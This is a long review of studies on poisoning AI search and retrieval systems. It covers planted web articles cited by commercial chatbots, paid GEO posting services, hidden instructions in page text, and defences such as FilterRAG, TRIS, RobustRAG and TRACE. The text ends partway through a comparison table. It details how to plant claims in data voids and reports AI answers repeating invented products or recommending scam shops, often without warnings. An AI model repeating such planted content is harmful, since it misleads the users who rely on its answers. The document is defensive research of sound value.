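In two studies from October 2026, researchers put invented claims on public websites and then asked commercial AI systems about them. In one, eight of ten AI search platforms cited an invented concept within seven days. In the other, 31% of answers used or linked to a single page the researchers had published on an obscure topic. Unlike the simulated runs of STORM and Co-STORM, these tests included real indexing, ranking and filtering. But most of the questions were about things that almost nothing else on the web covered, so the planted text had little competition.

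### An invented concept on ten platforms

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese services, including ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Wenxin and DeepSeek. They first asked each platform 120 ordinary questions and recorded the websites it cited. The 20 most-cited sites received 20.5% of the citations on DeepSeek and 70.8% on Wenxin. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of a platform's ten most-cited sites. Some platforms also favored their owners' sites. About a quarter of Doubao's citations went to sites affiliated with ByteDance, 13.5 times those sites' share on other platforms.

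In April 2026, the researchers published 27 articles across nine platforms on three topics: an invented engineering concept, an invented keyboard, and whether AI will replace junior programmers. Each article contained markers, distinctive names, phrases or figures that had not appeared in AI answers or web searches beforehand. A marker in a later answer therefore shows that the answer used the planted text, even if it didn't link to it, but not that the answer recommended anything.

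Of the 1,004 answers the platforms gave over the first week, 176 (17.5%) cited one of the articles and 75 (7.5%) contained a marker. The paper's more prominent rates are higher because they include only answers from the day a platform first cited an article on that topic.

| Topic | Platforms that cited it | Citation rate after first citation | Marker rate after first citation |
|---|---|---|---|
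| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

If the count starts at the first citation, the same 176 answers make up 47% of 375 answers. This excludes the delay before a platform finds an article, but it also leaves out every platform that never found one, so the 17.5% figure is a better guide to what a user would have seen that week.

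The platforms often cited an article without using its distinctive claims. Perplexity cited the articles on the invented concept in 37.1% of its answers, but none of those answers contained a marker. The keyboard had a citation rate of 36.4% but a marker rate of only 4.7%. The opinion topic did worst on both measures. This may be because many genuine articles already discuss it, but the three topics differ in too many ways to isolate a cause.

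### Ten more topics

Liu and colleagues then repeated the test with ten invented everyday topics. They published three posts on each and asked every platform three questions per topic each day for a week. That gave 210 answers per topic.

| Invented topic | Citation rate | Marker rate | Platforms that cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography project | 58.1% | 56.2% | 8 of 10 |
| Snack shop | 51.0% | 47.6% | 7 of 10 |
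| Bookstore | 36.2% | 31.9% | 5 of 10 |
| Abstract concept | 36.2% | 34.8% | 6 of 10 |
| Soymilk shop | 35.2% | 30.5% | 5 of 10 |
| Theme park | 32.4% | 28.1% | 5 of 10 |
| TV show | 29.5% | 24.3% | 6 of 10 |
| Toy | 22.9% | 17.6% | 4 of 10 |
| Smart-home device | 22.4% | 16.7% | 3 of 10 |
| Aroma storage box | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 of 10 |
| All topics | 32.4% | 28.8% | |

The storage box failed, apparently because the platforms misread or rewrote its name, so their searches never led to the posts. The toy and the smart-home device reached only three or four platforms. DeepSeek cited none of the ten topics, and it had cited none of the original articles either.

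These rates come from favorable conditions, because the researchers used the three publishing platforms that had worked best in the first test. The published 95% interval for the citation rate, 30.4% to 34.4%, also looks too narrow because it treats all 2,100 answers as independent, although the same ten platforms answered the same questions day after day. The range across topics, from 0% to 58%, better indicates how a new topic might fare.

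In this test, there were 89 answers with a marker for every 100 with a citation, compared with 43 in the first test. The difference may come from how the researchers counted markers. The paper lists an invented name among the markers for the original concept. If names also counted for the new topics, an answer could have scored a marker by repeating the name in the question. The paper also lists the same two headline figures for the theme park and the photography project, so those figures alone couldn't show which post an answer had used.

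### Frequently and rarely cited publishing sites

New articles were much more likely to appear in answers when they were on sites that AI platforms already cited often. Liu and colleagues wrote a matched pair of articles about each of five little-known travel destinations. They published one article of each pair on a site that AI platforms often cited and the other on a site that the platforms rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site was the first to produce a citation or marker.

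The researchers then added more articles on the rarely cited sites. The first citation or marker appeared after 20 posts in the best case, while in the worst case, 40 posts on a blog they hosted themselves produced no citation within a week. In the abstract, they describe this as one article having more citation impact than over 20 others, but the test measured only how many posts it took to get a first citation or marker. The sites, topics and indexing times also varied together, so the results don't show how many articles on one kind of site equal one article on the other.

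Publishing more articles on one often-cited site brought diminishing returns. Six invented topics received between one and 20 articles each. The topic with one article got 24 citations across all platforms, and the topic with 20 got 128, about five times as many. Each number of articles was tested on a different topic, so differences between topics may also have affected the results. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the articles.

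The researchers removed all 27 original articles after 11 days and kept asking questions for four more days. Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the invented concept on each of those days, and several other platforms cited deleted articles at a low rate. This is probably because these systems work partly from stored copies.

### One page for each of 56 topics

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied data voids, subjects on which the web has little or no reliable content. They invented 56 claims that no existing page covered, such as a reason small aircraft at an air show are painted red, and published one page about each. Twenty-five days later they asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim, once each in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone. They sorted the 504 answers into four outcomes.

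| Outcome | Page's content in the answer | Link to the page | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | Yes | Yes | 144 (28.6%) |
| Used | Yes | No | 5 (1.0%) |
| Listed | No | Yes | 7 (1.4%) |
| Absent | No | No | 348 (69.0%) |

The first three outcomes count as successes and add up to 31.0%. "Cited" is narrower here than in most studies, since a link without the page's content counts only as "listed". When these models took content from the page, they nearly always linked to it, so a reader could have seen where the claim came from. That isn't true of every brand ChatGPT mentions.

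Success depended mostly on how visible the website was. High-visibility pages were on a domain more than six years old that other sites linked to and Google indexed automatically. Medium-visibility pages were on new domains that the researchers had submitted to Google by hand, and low-visibility pages were on new domains that they left for search engines to find.

| Visibility | Topics | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
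|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| Medium | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| Low | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros probably occurred because the search index lacked those pages, not because the models were cautious. Excluding the low-visibility pages, the success rate was 42.3%. "Visibility" combines a domain's age, links and indexing, so the study can't show which of these mattered. Each topic also had only one level of visibility, and results varied a good deal by topic, with models citing some pages in none of nine answers and one page in all nine.

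Guerra and colleagues found no significant difference between the three models, whose overall rates were between 30% and 33%. However, Gemini used or linked to high-visibility pages twice as often as ChatGPT did, but to medium-visibility pages only a third as often. The statistical analysis estimated one overall effect per model, so opposite differences like these could cancel out. A user's choice of model may therefore matter more than the paper concludes, depending on where the text is.

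Asking skeptically made little difference to whether the page was used. The success rate was 28% for skeptical questions, 31% for neutral ones and 34% for excited ones, differences that could be due to chance. Of the five kinds of claim tested, those posed as loaded questions that assumed a conspiracy had the lowest odds of success, perhaps because they trigger safeguards.

Of the 149 answers that cited or used a page, only 40 (26.8%) included any warning, such as a remark that a claim was unverified. Skeptical questions helped more here, with warnings in 41% of the relevant answers, compared with 16% for neutral questions. Even so, most of the relevant answers to skeptical questions presented an invented claim with no sign that it rested on one unknown page.

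### Questions that already contain the invented name

All of these questions contained the invented term or claim, which makes an answer much easier to influence. If someone asks whether the Quennby kettle is safe, the model's search queries will almost certainly include "Quennby", and only the planted pages contain that word. No other page contradicts them, and the model has no prior knowledge of the brand. Because the question is about Quennby, the brand also doesn't have to compete with other kettles for a place in the answer.

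An open-ended request for a good kettle has none of these advantages, so exposure and the conditional mention rate are both likely to be lower.

Guerra and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their scenario assumes that someone has already told a parent about an invented supplement, and they tested questions that name the subject, not questions about which supplements are safe for children. The 31% therefore isn't a recommendation rate. When they added two more phrases from each page to the neutral questions, success rose from 31% to 39%. This fits the explanation, but the gain was only 13 answers out of 168.

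An experiment by the marketer Deana Burke in summer 2026 had a similar result. She invented a deodorant brand and, according to it-daily's *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf*, gave it a three-page website and one blog post, with no fake reviews. The vendor blog Dataiads reports that ChatGPT named the brand first in all four answers to two narrowly worded requests, while an established brand stayed dominant on 13 broad ones. Dataiads also reports that Claude and Gemini never named Burke's brand, but MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) reports that "other LLMs" recommended it too.

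Burke's narrow requests didn't need to contain the brand name. When a request is so specific that few pages match it, an unknown product can have little competition. It may therefore be useful to distinguish requests by how much other relevant text the search finds. A question containing an invented name is the extreme case of finding little.

### The trade in AI visibility

AI models can also recommend an invented product in response to a broad request, as China's state broadcaster showed in its annual consumer rights program on 15 March 2026. The program featured a fictional fitness wristband, the Apollo-9, with impossible specifications. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that an industry insider used GEO software to produce more than ten fake articles about it. When he asked AI models to recommend smart health bracelets, two listed the Apollo-9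 prominently, according to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI*.

Reports differ on who invented the wristband. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) attributes it to the broadcaster's reporters, while *AI Poisoning* (China Media Project, 2026) attributes it to an insider working at the broadcaster's request. The demonstration shows that planted articles can affect the answer to an open request. Viewers saw two models list the product but don't know how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown.

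The program mainly targeted the vendors. The broadcaster's English-language service, CGTN (2026), reported that some GEO companies publish large volumes of promotional articles so that AI models will pick them up. Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* cites the research firm iiMedia's estimate that China's GEO market grew 67% in 2025 to 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion). That figure covers the whole industry, much of which may be ordinary marketing.

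Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 vendors, eight in the Chinese market and five in the English-language one. Advertised entry prices ran from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. Most vendors offered to monitor AI answers and to write or rewrite content. Fewer advertised posting that content across several websites, and the paper gives their number as three in its text but six in its table. Nobody has independently checked the vendors' advertised claims about clients and results.

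The researchers tested such a service by buying the cheapest option from one Chinese vendor for $14. They gave the vendor an invented research topic that none of the ten AI platforms had any information about. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five public websites, using accounts that had previously posted on unrelated commercial subjects. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated markers from it.

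The markers did not exist online before the purchase, which is strong evidence that the purchase led to the citation. But this was a single purchase, on a subject with no competing pages, and the paper reports a success on only one platform. The result doesn't show how often vendors succeed or whether spending $14 would help a kettle brand.

The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reports that some users still received recommendations for the wristband a day after the broadcast, but that most chatbots had since been updated to identify it as fake. Lawyers took the broadcast as a sign of what regulators will do next. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China* describes new official attention to mass-produced synthetic promotional content. In August, Caixin Global warned that similar methods could mislead investors.

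### A hot-dog champion and a hostile article

In the best-known English-language case, BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes how he got ChatGPT and Google's AI to name him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists (*I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*). He told Scientific American's podcast that he had published one article on his personal website, which gets little traffic (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*). The article described an invented contest in South Dakota.

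Hardly anyone else had written about technology reporters eating hot dogs, so this too was a data void. Germain's success doesn't show that one blog post could change an answer about the best phone.

After his story appeared, Gizmodo's *You Can Hack ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* found that Google's AI summary denied that any prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. In response to further questions, it referred to a case of misinformation. ChatGPT had apparently dropped the claim too. The answers may have changed because the companies fixed their systems or corrected this one claim, or just because the models could now find newly published news articles.

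AI systems can also repeat planted text even when a company has published its own account of itself. For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, the search marketing company Ahrefs invented a brand, gave it an official page of questions and answers, and published a false investigation of it on Medium. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all relied more on the Medium article than on the official page, and repeated the article's false details, including the founder's name. This suggests that filling a data void with accurate information may not be enough to keep false claims out of AI answers, though the test covered one brand and Ahrefs sells services to companies worried about this problem.

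Forums have also had to respond. The r/biohackers ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement removes a target for supplement promoters, but it also stops sincere users from starting such discussions. Nobody has published figures comparing AI answers about these compounds before and after the ban.

### Showing a risky shop and recommending it

A shopping test by the company Podqi in November 2026 most clearly separates showing a site from recommending it. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. The test produced 6,795 answers, according to *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026). Podqi looked for risky sites, including shops that impersonate real retailers, reuse the names of defunct ones or sell counterfeits.

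Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% presented it without comment and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of such answers.

The 57% is a conditional rate and is easy to misread as the share of all answers that recommended a scam. If Podqi asked each chatbot the same number of questions, about 9% of all answers showed a risky site, and about 5% recommended one:

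9% × 57% ≈ 5%

The 34% without comment is also a concern, because a shopper who asked where to buy a brand may take any link as a suggestion.

Podqi's test used whatever was already on the web, so it doesn't show that anyone had written text to influence AI models. A fake shop may appear just because it looks like a real one. Smaller brands fared worse, which fits FORGE's finding that models were easier to mislead in less familiar categories. Questions about regional websites were especially likely to bring up risky sites.

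The security firm Netcraft asked four assistants for the login pages of large banks and retailers and found malicious links in 1.7% of the results (*Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*). The lower figure is plausible for such well-known companies, but Netcraft counted different links and asked different questions.

OpenAI has removed some fraudulent shops. A ChatGPT representative said the fraudulent websites were no longer in its search index, according to Gadget Review's *ChatGPT Shopping Results Are Being Hijacked by Scammers*. This protects shoppers from those sites, but a scammer can open another one under a new address.

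### Publishing false text for research

Zhang and colleagues used a simulation for ethical reasons. Liu and colleagues and Guerra and colleagues published false content on the live web but tried to limit the harm. Both teams invented the people and institutions they cited. Liu and colleagues also excluded health, finance, politics and public safety. Guerra and colleagues included health, law and politics but avoided claims about living people and medical advice that readers could act on.

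Those limits may not have removed all risk of harm. One of Guerra and colleagues' pages claimed that an invented hair tool could cure headaches, and eight of the nine answers about the tool cited that page. A stranger was unlikely to ask about the tool, and the researchers took all their pages offline afterward. But the more often answers cite such a page, the more likely it is to harm someone who does ask.

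Cleaning up after the tests was harder than publishing the posts. Liu and colleagues deleted the posts they controlled within four weeks of each phase and later asked all ten platforms about the topics again. They found that answers can keep citing deleted text for days. They could only ask the vendor and the websites to delete the vendor's 13 posts.

In a less careful experiment, the blogger Ron Stoner invented a world championship in a card game, named himself the winner, and added the claim to Wikipedia with a reference to his own website. Several language models repeated it. By his account, the false entry stayed on Wikipedia from early 2025 until minutes after he published the story. Until then, anyone who looked up the game could have read it, whether or not they used AI.

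Both research teams also reported their findings to the companies. Liu and colleagues contacted all ten platforms, and six (Doubao, Qwen, Kimi, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI) replied that they would consider the findings in future improvements. The paper does not describe any of them committing to a specific change.

Guerra and colleagues separately reported to OpenAI that ChatGPT's website was sending users' browsers a record of the model's search queries and the pages it retrieved, along with internal data on how it decides whether to search further. Such a record could help an attacker work out what the model looks for. OpenAI first classed the report as informational. It later acknowledged that some of the exposure was unintended and removed the most sensitive data, but kept the search records available because the website uses them to display answers.

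## What defences catch and what they cost

To defend against injected text, companies that run AI search can block or demote certain sites, screen the retrieved passages, change how the model combines them, or check the finished answer. The most effective published defences were mostly tested against planted false facts or commands to the model. Defences tested against ordinary-looking promotion either caught little of it or also removed a lot of genuine content.

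### Blocking or demoting sites

The simplest defence is to ignore sites where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues blocked the eight user-generated sites in their study and ran all 176 questions through Co-STORM with and without the block. Blocking completely stops injected text on those sites from influencing the agent's report, because the agent never receives it.

Co-STORM retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and didn't search more to replace the missing pages. Its reports shrank from 547 words to 514. A separate language model graded the reports from 1 to 5 on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average grade fell only from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of how much the sources differed fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

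These scores may miss much of what blocking removes. Zhang and colleagues point out that the grades mainly reflect how well the underlying model writes, and that the measure of source diversity doesn't fully capture informal, first-person accounts. A well-written report on cancelling Comcast could get a high grade with nothing from people who have tried it. The claim in the paper's abstract that blocking degrades the reports rests more on the likely loss of such accounts than on the 0.04-point drop.

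The test covered only Co-STORM. OmniThink retrieves fewer pages and draws more of them from user-generated sites, so it might lose more. A fixed blocklist also misses other sites where strangers can publish.

*One Polluted Page Is Enough* tested a milder approach that keeps all the pages but reorders them, with editorial pages first, commercial pages next and user-generated pages last. Across six open models on FORGE, the paper's benchmark of invented brands, the pooled fooled rate fell from 50.4% to 42.1%. The rate fell for every model, but the decrease was statistically significant for only three. Re-ranking removed about one in six fake recommendations and discarded no legitimate ones.

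This result may understate how much re-ranking would help against a planted forum comment. FORGE changed the brand on the three top-ranked pages regardless of who published them, and only about a third of those pages were user-generated. Re-ranking therefore left many altered shop and magazine pages near the top. On the real web, a stranger would find it much harder to alter such pages than to post a forum comment.

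### Looking for unnatural text

Some attacks optimize strings of characters that look like gibberish, and a filter can catch these by measuring perplexity. For a passage of n words, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(word | earlier words))

where p is the probability that a language model gives to each word. If the model gives every word a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary sentences score low and gibberish scores high, so the usual filter discards passages above some limit.

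Zhang and colleagues tested whether this works on promotional sentences. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 300 snippets containing an injected sentence and 300 genuine ones of similar length. They also tried log-rank, which uses each word's position in the model's list of likely next words, and Binoculars, which compares how two versions of GPT-2 score the same text.

They summarized each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random injected snippet as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

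| Measure | Genuine snippets | Injected snippets | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity (apparently as a logarithm) | 3.51 | 3.29 | 0.675 |
| Log-rank | 1.88 | 1.78 | 0.615 |
| Binoculars | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.650 |

The injected snippets scored lower than real posts on all three measures, so they were more predictable to the models. The AUROC values fit these averages only if a low score counts as suspicious. A normal filter, which treats high perplexity as suspicious, would have an AUROC of 1 − 0.675 = 0.325, which is worse than guessing.

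Reversing the filter wouldn't help much. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a cutoff that caught half of the injected snippets would also discard about 31% of the genuine ones. Genuine snippets presumably far outnumber injected ones, so nearly everything the filter removed would be genuine.

An operator could instead ask a language model to judge each snippet. Zhang and colleagues estimate that screening only user-generated pages would increase the three research agents' model calls by 7% to 11%, and that screening every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. They didn't measure how many injected sentences this would catch. A small classifier would use less compute per snippet, but nobody has a suitable set of labeled examples to train it on. The classifier would also sometimes discard honest posts that mention a brand.

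### Filters designed for PoisonedRAG

Filters do much better against PoisonedRAG, the closed-corpus attack that plants false answers to known questions. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe FilterRAG, which relies on the fact that these passages pack the question and the false answer into a few lines. A small language model first answers the question from each retrieved passage alone. The software then looks for words in the passage that match the question or that answer, including words with similar meanings, and calculates

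Density = occurrences of matching words / number of different words in the passage

FilterRAG discards passages with a density of 0.2 or more. The table shows the results with GPT-3.5.

| | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FilterRAG | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack, FilterRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 94.0% | 8.2% | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| MS-MARCO | 82.0% | 9.0% | 85.9% | 82.0% |
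| Natural Questions | 88.0% | 3.0% | 83.1% | 75.6% |

The remaining success rates are close to those without any attack (1% to 8%), which are above zero because a model sometimes gives the attacker's answer by itself. Accuracy fell more with Llama 3 as the answering model, by 9 to 16 points. With GPT-4 on MS-MARCO, lowering the filter's limit from 0.2 to 0.1 cut the attack's success rate from 9% to 5%, but accuracy fell from 84.0% to 62.4% because the filter discarded more genuine passages.

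A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the fixed limit with a trained classifier that combines density with perplexity and other features. It kept GPT-3.5's accuracy under attack within about two points of its accuracy without one. Its training examples included passages that GPT-4o had written to imitate PoisonedRAG's, so it may have learned to recognize that attack in particular.

The test conditions were also favorable because each test gave the filter two injected and two genuine passages but needed only two for the answer. A perfect filter would therefore always leave enough genuine text. Edemacu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested other kinds of attack. A short, helpful forum reply tends to repeat the words of the question and its answer, so FilterRAG might discard genuine advice about kettles along with planted praise.

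Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three checks on each set of retrieved passages:

- A clustering check computes new embeddings with a different model from the one used for the search, groups similar passages and keeps the largest group.
- A structural check looks for the two-part format of PoisonedRAG's passages.
- A consistency check asks a language model whether each passage contradicts the answer it would give without any documents.

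By default, TRIS relies on the clustering and structural checks and uses the consistency check only when those two disagree. The researchers tested this setup on 100 questions per dataset, with five injected passages per question and 50 passages retrieved.

| | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, TRIS | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack, TRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 67% | 3% | 76% | 74% |
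| HotpotQA | 87% | 14% | 74% | 58% |
| MS-MARCO | 64% | 4% | 82% | 76% |

On Natural Questions, the structural check alone reduced the attack's success rate from 67% to 4%. Most of the benefit on that dataset therefore came from recognizing the format of one particular attack. A forum comment praising a product need not follow that format, so these results are weak evidence about defending against web-content pollution.

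The clustering and structural checks took about 12 milliseconds per question. Running both along with the consistency check on every question took about 15 seconds and raised the attack's success rate from 3% to 9%, because the consistency check sometimes discarded genuine passages. The extra time helped more against a version of the attack optimized against the search model. The full system reduced its success rate from about 74% to 28%, while the two quick checks reduced it only to 53%.

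The consistency check depends on information from the model's training. When Bin Munir and colleagues asked ten questions about events after that training, the check was inconclusive on all ten and kept every passage. The same would probably happen with an invented brand like Quennby.

### Removing hidden instructions

Web pages can contain text that a model reads but a visitor doesn't see, such as descriptions attached to images. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built a benchmark of 6,200 pages in the style of social media to test whether models follow instructions planted in such text. They combined three defences: removing hidden elements from each page, replacing or deleting deceptive characters, and making the model rewrite any sentence that didn't cite a retrieved passage.

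Models followed the planted instructions in 24.9% of cases with no defence, 13.1% when the software only removed hidden elements, and 4.7% with all three defences. On 2,350 real blogs, forums and documentation pages, the combined defences lowered the rate from 22.7% to 4.3%. Cleaning the pages added only about 3% to the response time and reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points.

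This is worthwhile for an operator worried about commands, but the benchmark doesn't measure persuasion by ordinary text. Even among commands, about half of the remaining failures came from instructions in the visible text. A forum comment praising Quennby is visible and contains no command, so the cleaning wouldn't remove it. The citation rule wouldn't exclude it either, since the model could cite the comment.

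### Answering from each passage separately

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the passages together, so one injected passage can change how it uses the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. If one of ten passages is injected, it can corrupt only one of the ten answers.

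Answers that use different words are hard to combine. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer, so "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" both count toward "Everest". It then gives the model only the most frequent keywords and asks for a final answer.

Another version works one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities that the model assigns when reading each passage alone. A probability can't exceed 1, so one injected passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. Suppose the leading token has a total of A across the genuine passages and the runner-up has a total of B. In the setup for short answers, k′ injected passages can't change the choice if

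A − B > k′

If nine genuine passages give "Everest" a total of 7.5 and the runner-up 0.8, one injected passage cannot close the gap of 6.7, whatever text it contains.

This limit lets Xiang and colleagues prove that some answers will stay correct whatever the injected passage contains, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. They call the share of questions with such answers the certifiable accuracy. With one injected passage among ten, it was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions about recent news, 31% to 38% on recent-news questions that needed a short written answer, and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions.

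RobustRAG's results against actual attacks were better than these worst-case figures. Planted commands and false facts succeeded in at most 15% of cases with the defence, compared with 37% to 100% without it.

Computing the guarantee requires the correct answer and the genuine passages, so it describes performance on a test set and can't certify the answer to a user's new question. It also requires useful genuine passages to outnumber injected ones. When half of the ten passages were injected, certifiable accuracy fell to zero, so RobustRAG could offer no guarantee for data voids like those in the live-web tests.

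With RobustRAG, short answers usually lost little accuracy, and seven points in the worst case. Long answers lost more, with biographies written by Mistral 7B scoring 78.4 out of 100 with ordinary RAG and between 63 and 71 with RobustRAG. Generating separate answers also takes more computation. In tests by Bin Munir and colleagues, RobustRAG needed 31 to 36 model calls per question, while TRIS usually needed one. But RobustRAG performed about as well as TRIS or better once they had tuned its settings, so they don't claim that TRIS blocks more attacks.

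*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid the loss of quality in long answers. The system also answers from each page separately, but it uses those answers only to decide which pages to trust. A classifier checks every pair of answers for contradictions (45 pairs for ten pages). The system then finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another and gives those pages to the model in full. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked pages.

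The gain was clearest on biographies. With GPT-4o-mini, a command planted in the last of ten pages reduced ordinary RAG's score from 81.0 to 9.8. Under the same attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 79.0 and RobustRAG scored 61.4. Shen and colleagues also prove that their method becomes more likely to exclude every injected page as the number of pages grows. The proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages and that the classifier rarely makes mistakes.

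### Why agreement suits facts better than recommendations

Both systems assume that honest sources tend to agree, which is reasonable when a question has one right answer. Shen and colleagues apply this assumption to products too, saying that a page written to promote one will contradict the genuine pages. Their example is a search for the best-selling sedan in the United States, which is close to a factual question.

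When a user asks for a good kettle, one page can recommend Quennby and another a well-known make without contradicting each other, so a contradiction check may flag neither. A check strict enough to treat different recommendations as contradictions will also find contradictions among the genuine pages.

Counting votes could help the planted name. In FORGE's restaurant questions, the invented restaurant had three pages supporting it and most real ones had only one, so it would win a simple vote. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG report results on factual questions and biographies, but not on recommendations.

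### Telling the model to be skeptical

Prompting a model to be careful can make it easier to fool. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* tested a prompt that advised caution about unfamiliar brands and asked the model to give more weight to claims supported by several sources. With this prompt, the pooled fooled rate rose by 10.5 percentage points. The rate rose by an average of 24 points for the six closed models, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but fell by an average of about 3 points for the six open models.

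The prompt did the most harm where models had been relatively safe. The fooled rate rose by 32 points for smartphones and 6 for restaurants, but fell by 11 for skincare. The researchers think the prompt makes a model examine an unfamiliar name it would otherwise ignore, much as reasoning seems to.

The wording suggests another explanation. The invented brand appeared on three pages, more than most real brands did, so a model looking for support from several sources could have found more for it than for them.

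Part of the increase may also come from how FORGE scores answers. A model told to be skeptical might be more likely to name the brand to warn against it, and FORGE would still count that answer as fooled. The result is still good evidence that the prompt didn't keep invented names out of answers.

### Filtering the recommended brands

The same researchers tested two filters that check the brands in an answer after the model has written it. The prior filter keeps a brand only if the same model could have named it without reading any web pages. The agreement filter keeps a brand only if at least four of the ten retrieved pages mention it.

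| | Invented brands removed | Legitimate recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|
| Prior filter (six open models) | 95% | 68% |
| Agreement filter (all twelve models) | 90% | 63% |

Losses of this size would cut a list of five real brands to about two. The prior filter also defeats much of the purpose of searching, because it discards any good product that the model didn't learn about in training. Small companies would be affected most. Without search, ChatGPT's model rarely named the little-known software vendors that Chen and Koudas tracked, so this filter would probably remove them from most answers.

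The agreement filter would have a similar effect on restaurants, since few appear on four of the ten pages. The invented name was on exactly three pages in every test of the filter, so the 90% may not apply to other cases.

### Checking a finished report

Injected text might still leave signs in the finished report. Zhang and colleagues compared each report that named an invented product with a clean report on the same question. They measured how similar the two reports' embeddings were, with identical texts scoring 1. As a baseline, they compared clean reports on different questions within the same topic.

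| | Altered and clean report, same question | Two clean reports, same topic |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 0.857 | 0.723 |
| STORM | 0.889 | 0.796 |
| OmniThink | 0.858 | 0.758 |

The altered reports were more similar to their clean versions than clean reports on the same topic were to each other. A second measure, based on matching individual words in context, gave the same result. This makes sense because the added sentence changes only a small part of a report.

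The baseline makes the test less informative, because two reports on different questions should differ even within one topic. A fairer baseline would be two clean reports on the same question, which would show how much an agent's reports vary without injected text. The method would also be hard to use, because an operator who suspects that a page contains injected text has no clean report to compare with.

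### Tracing an answer to its source

Tracing methods try to find the passage responsible for an answer. When somebody doubts an answer, RAGForensics prompts a language model to identify the passages in the collection that led to it. Xu and colleagues describe another method, from *Who Taught the Lie?*, that uses information from both the search and the answer to score how responsible each passage is.

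Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, present TRACE, which looks for the attacker's answer before the model replies. It calculates how strongly each word in a passage affects the probability that the model will start with "Yes, the answer is:". For a word with embedding x, this influence is the size of the gradient

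‖∇ₓ log P(opening phrase | passage)‖

A large value means a small change to the word's embedding would change the probability a lot. TRACE picks out influential words that recur in several passages, then repeats the calculation with each of those words in place of the opening phrase. It raises an alarm if influential words still recur.

TRACE was tested on PoisonedRAG, with five passages retrieved per question. At a balanced setting, it detected about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary questions. At its most sensitive setting, it detected 95% to 100% of attacks on three models, compared with 85% to 99% for RAGForensics. The comparison gives no false-alarm rates for either method. With Llama 3.1 8B, TRACE took 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 9 for RAGForensics. TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, which outside users of commercial models don't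 have.

False alarms are a bigger problem when genuine sources agree. Chen and colleagues selected 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, and ran them on three models. TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of these cases. It detects when several passages push the model toward the same answer, but not whether that answer is false. Five magazines that independently recommended the same kettle might also trigger it.

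When tracing correctly identifies a planted passage, the operator of a closed collection can delete it. A search company can only drop the page from its own index, which leaves the text on the web.

### Comparing the defences

The table brings together the main tests. The percentages come from different attacks, models and questions, so they can't rank the defences.

| Stage | Defence | Attack tested | Benefit | Cost |
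|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Blocking user-generated sites | None needed | Stops injected text on those sites | Grade down 0.04 of a point; first-hand experience lost |
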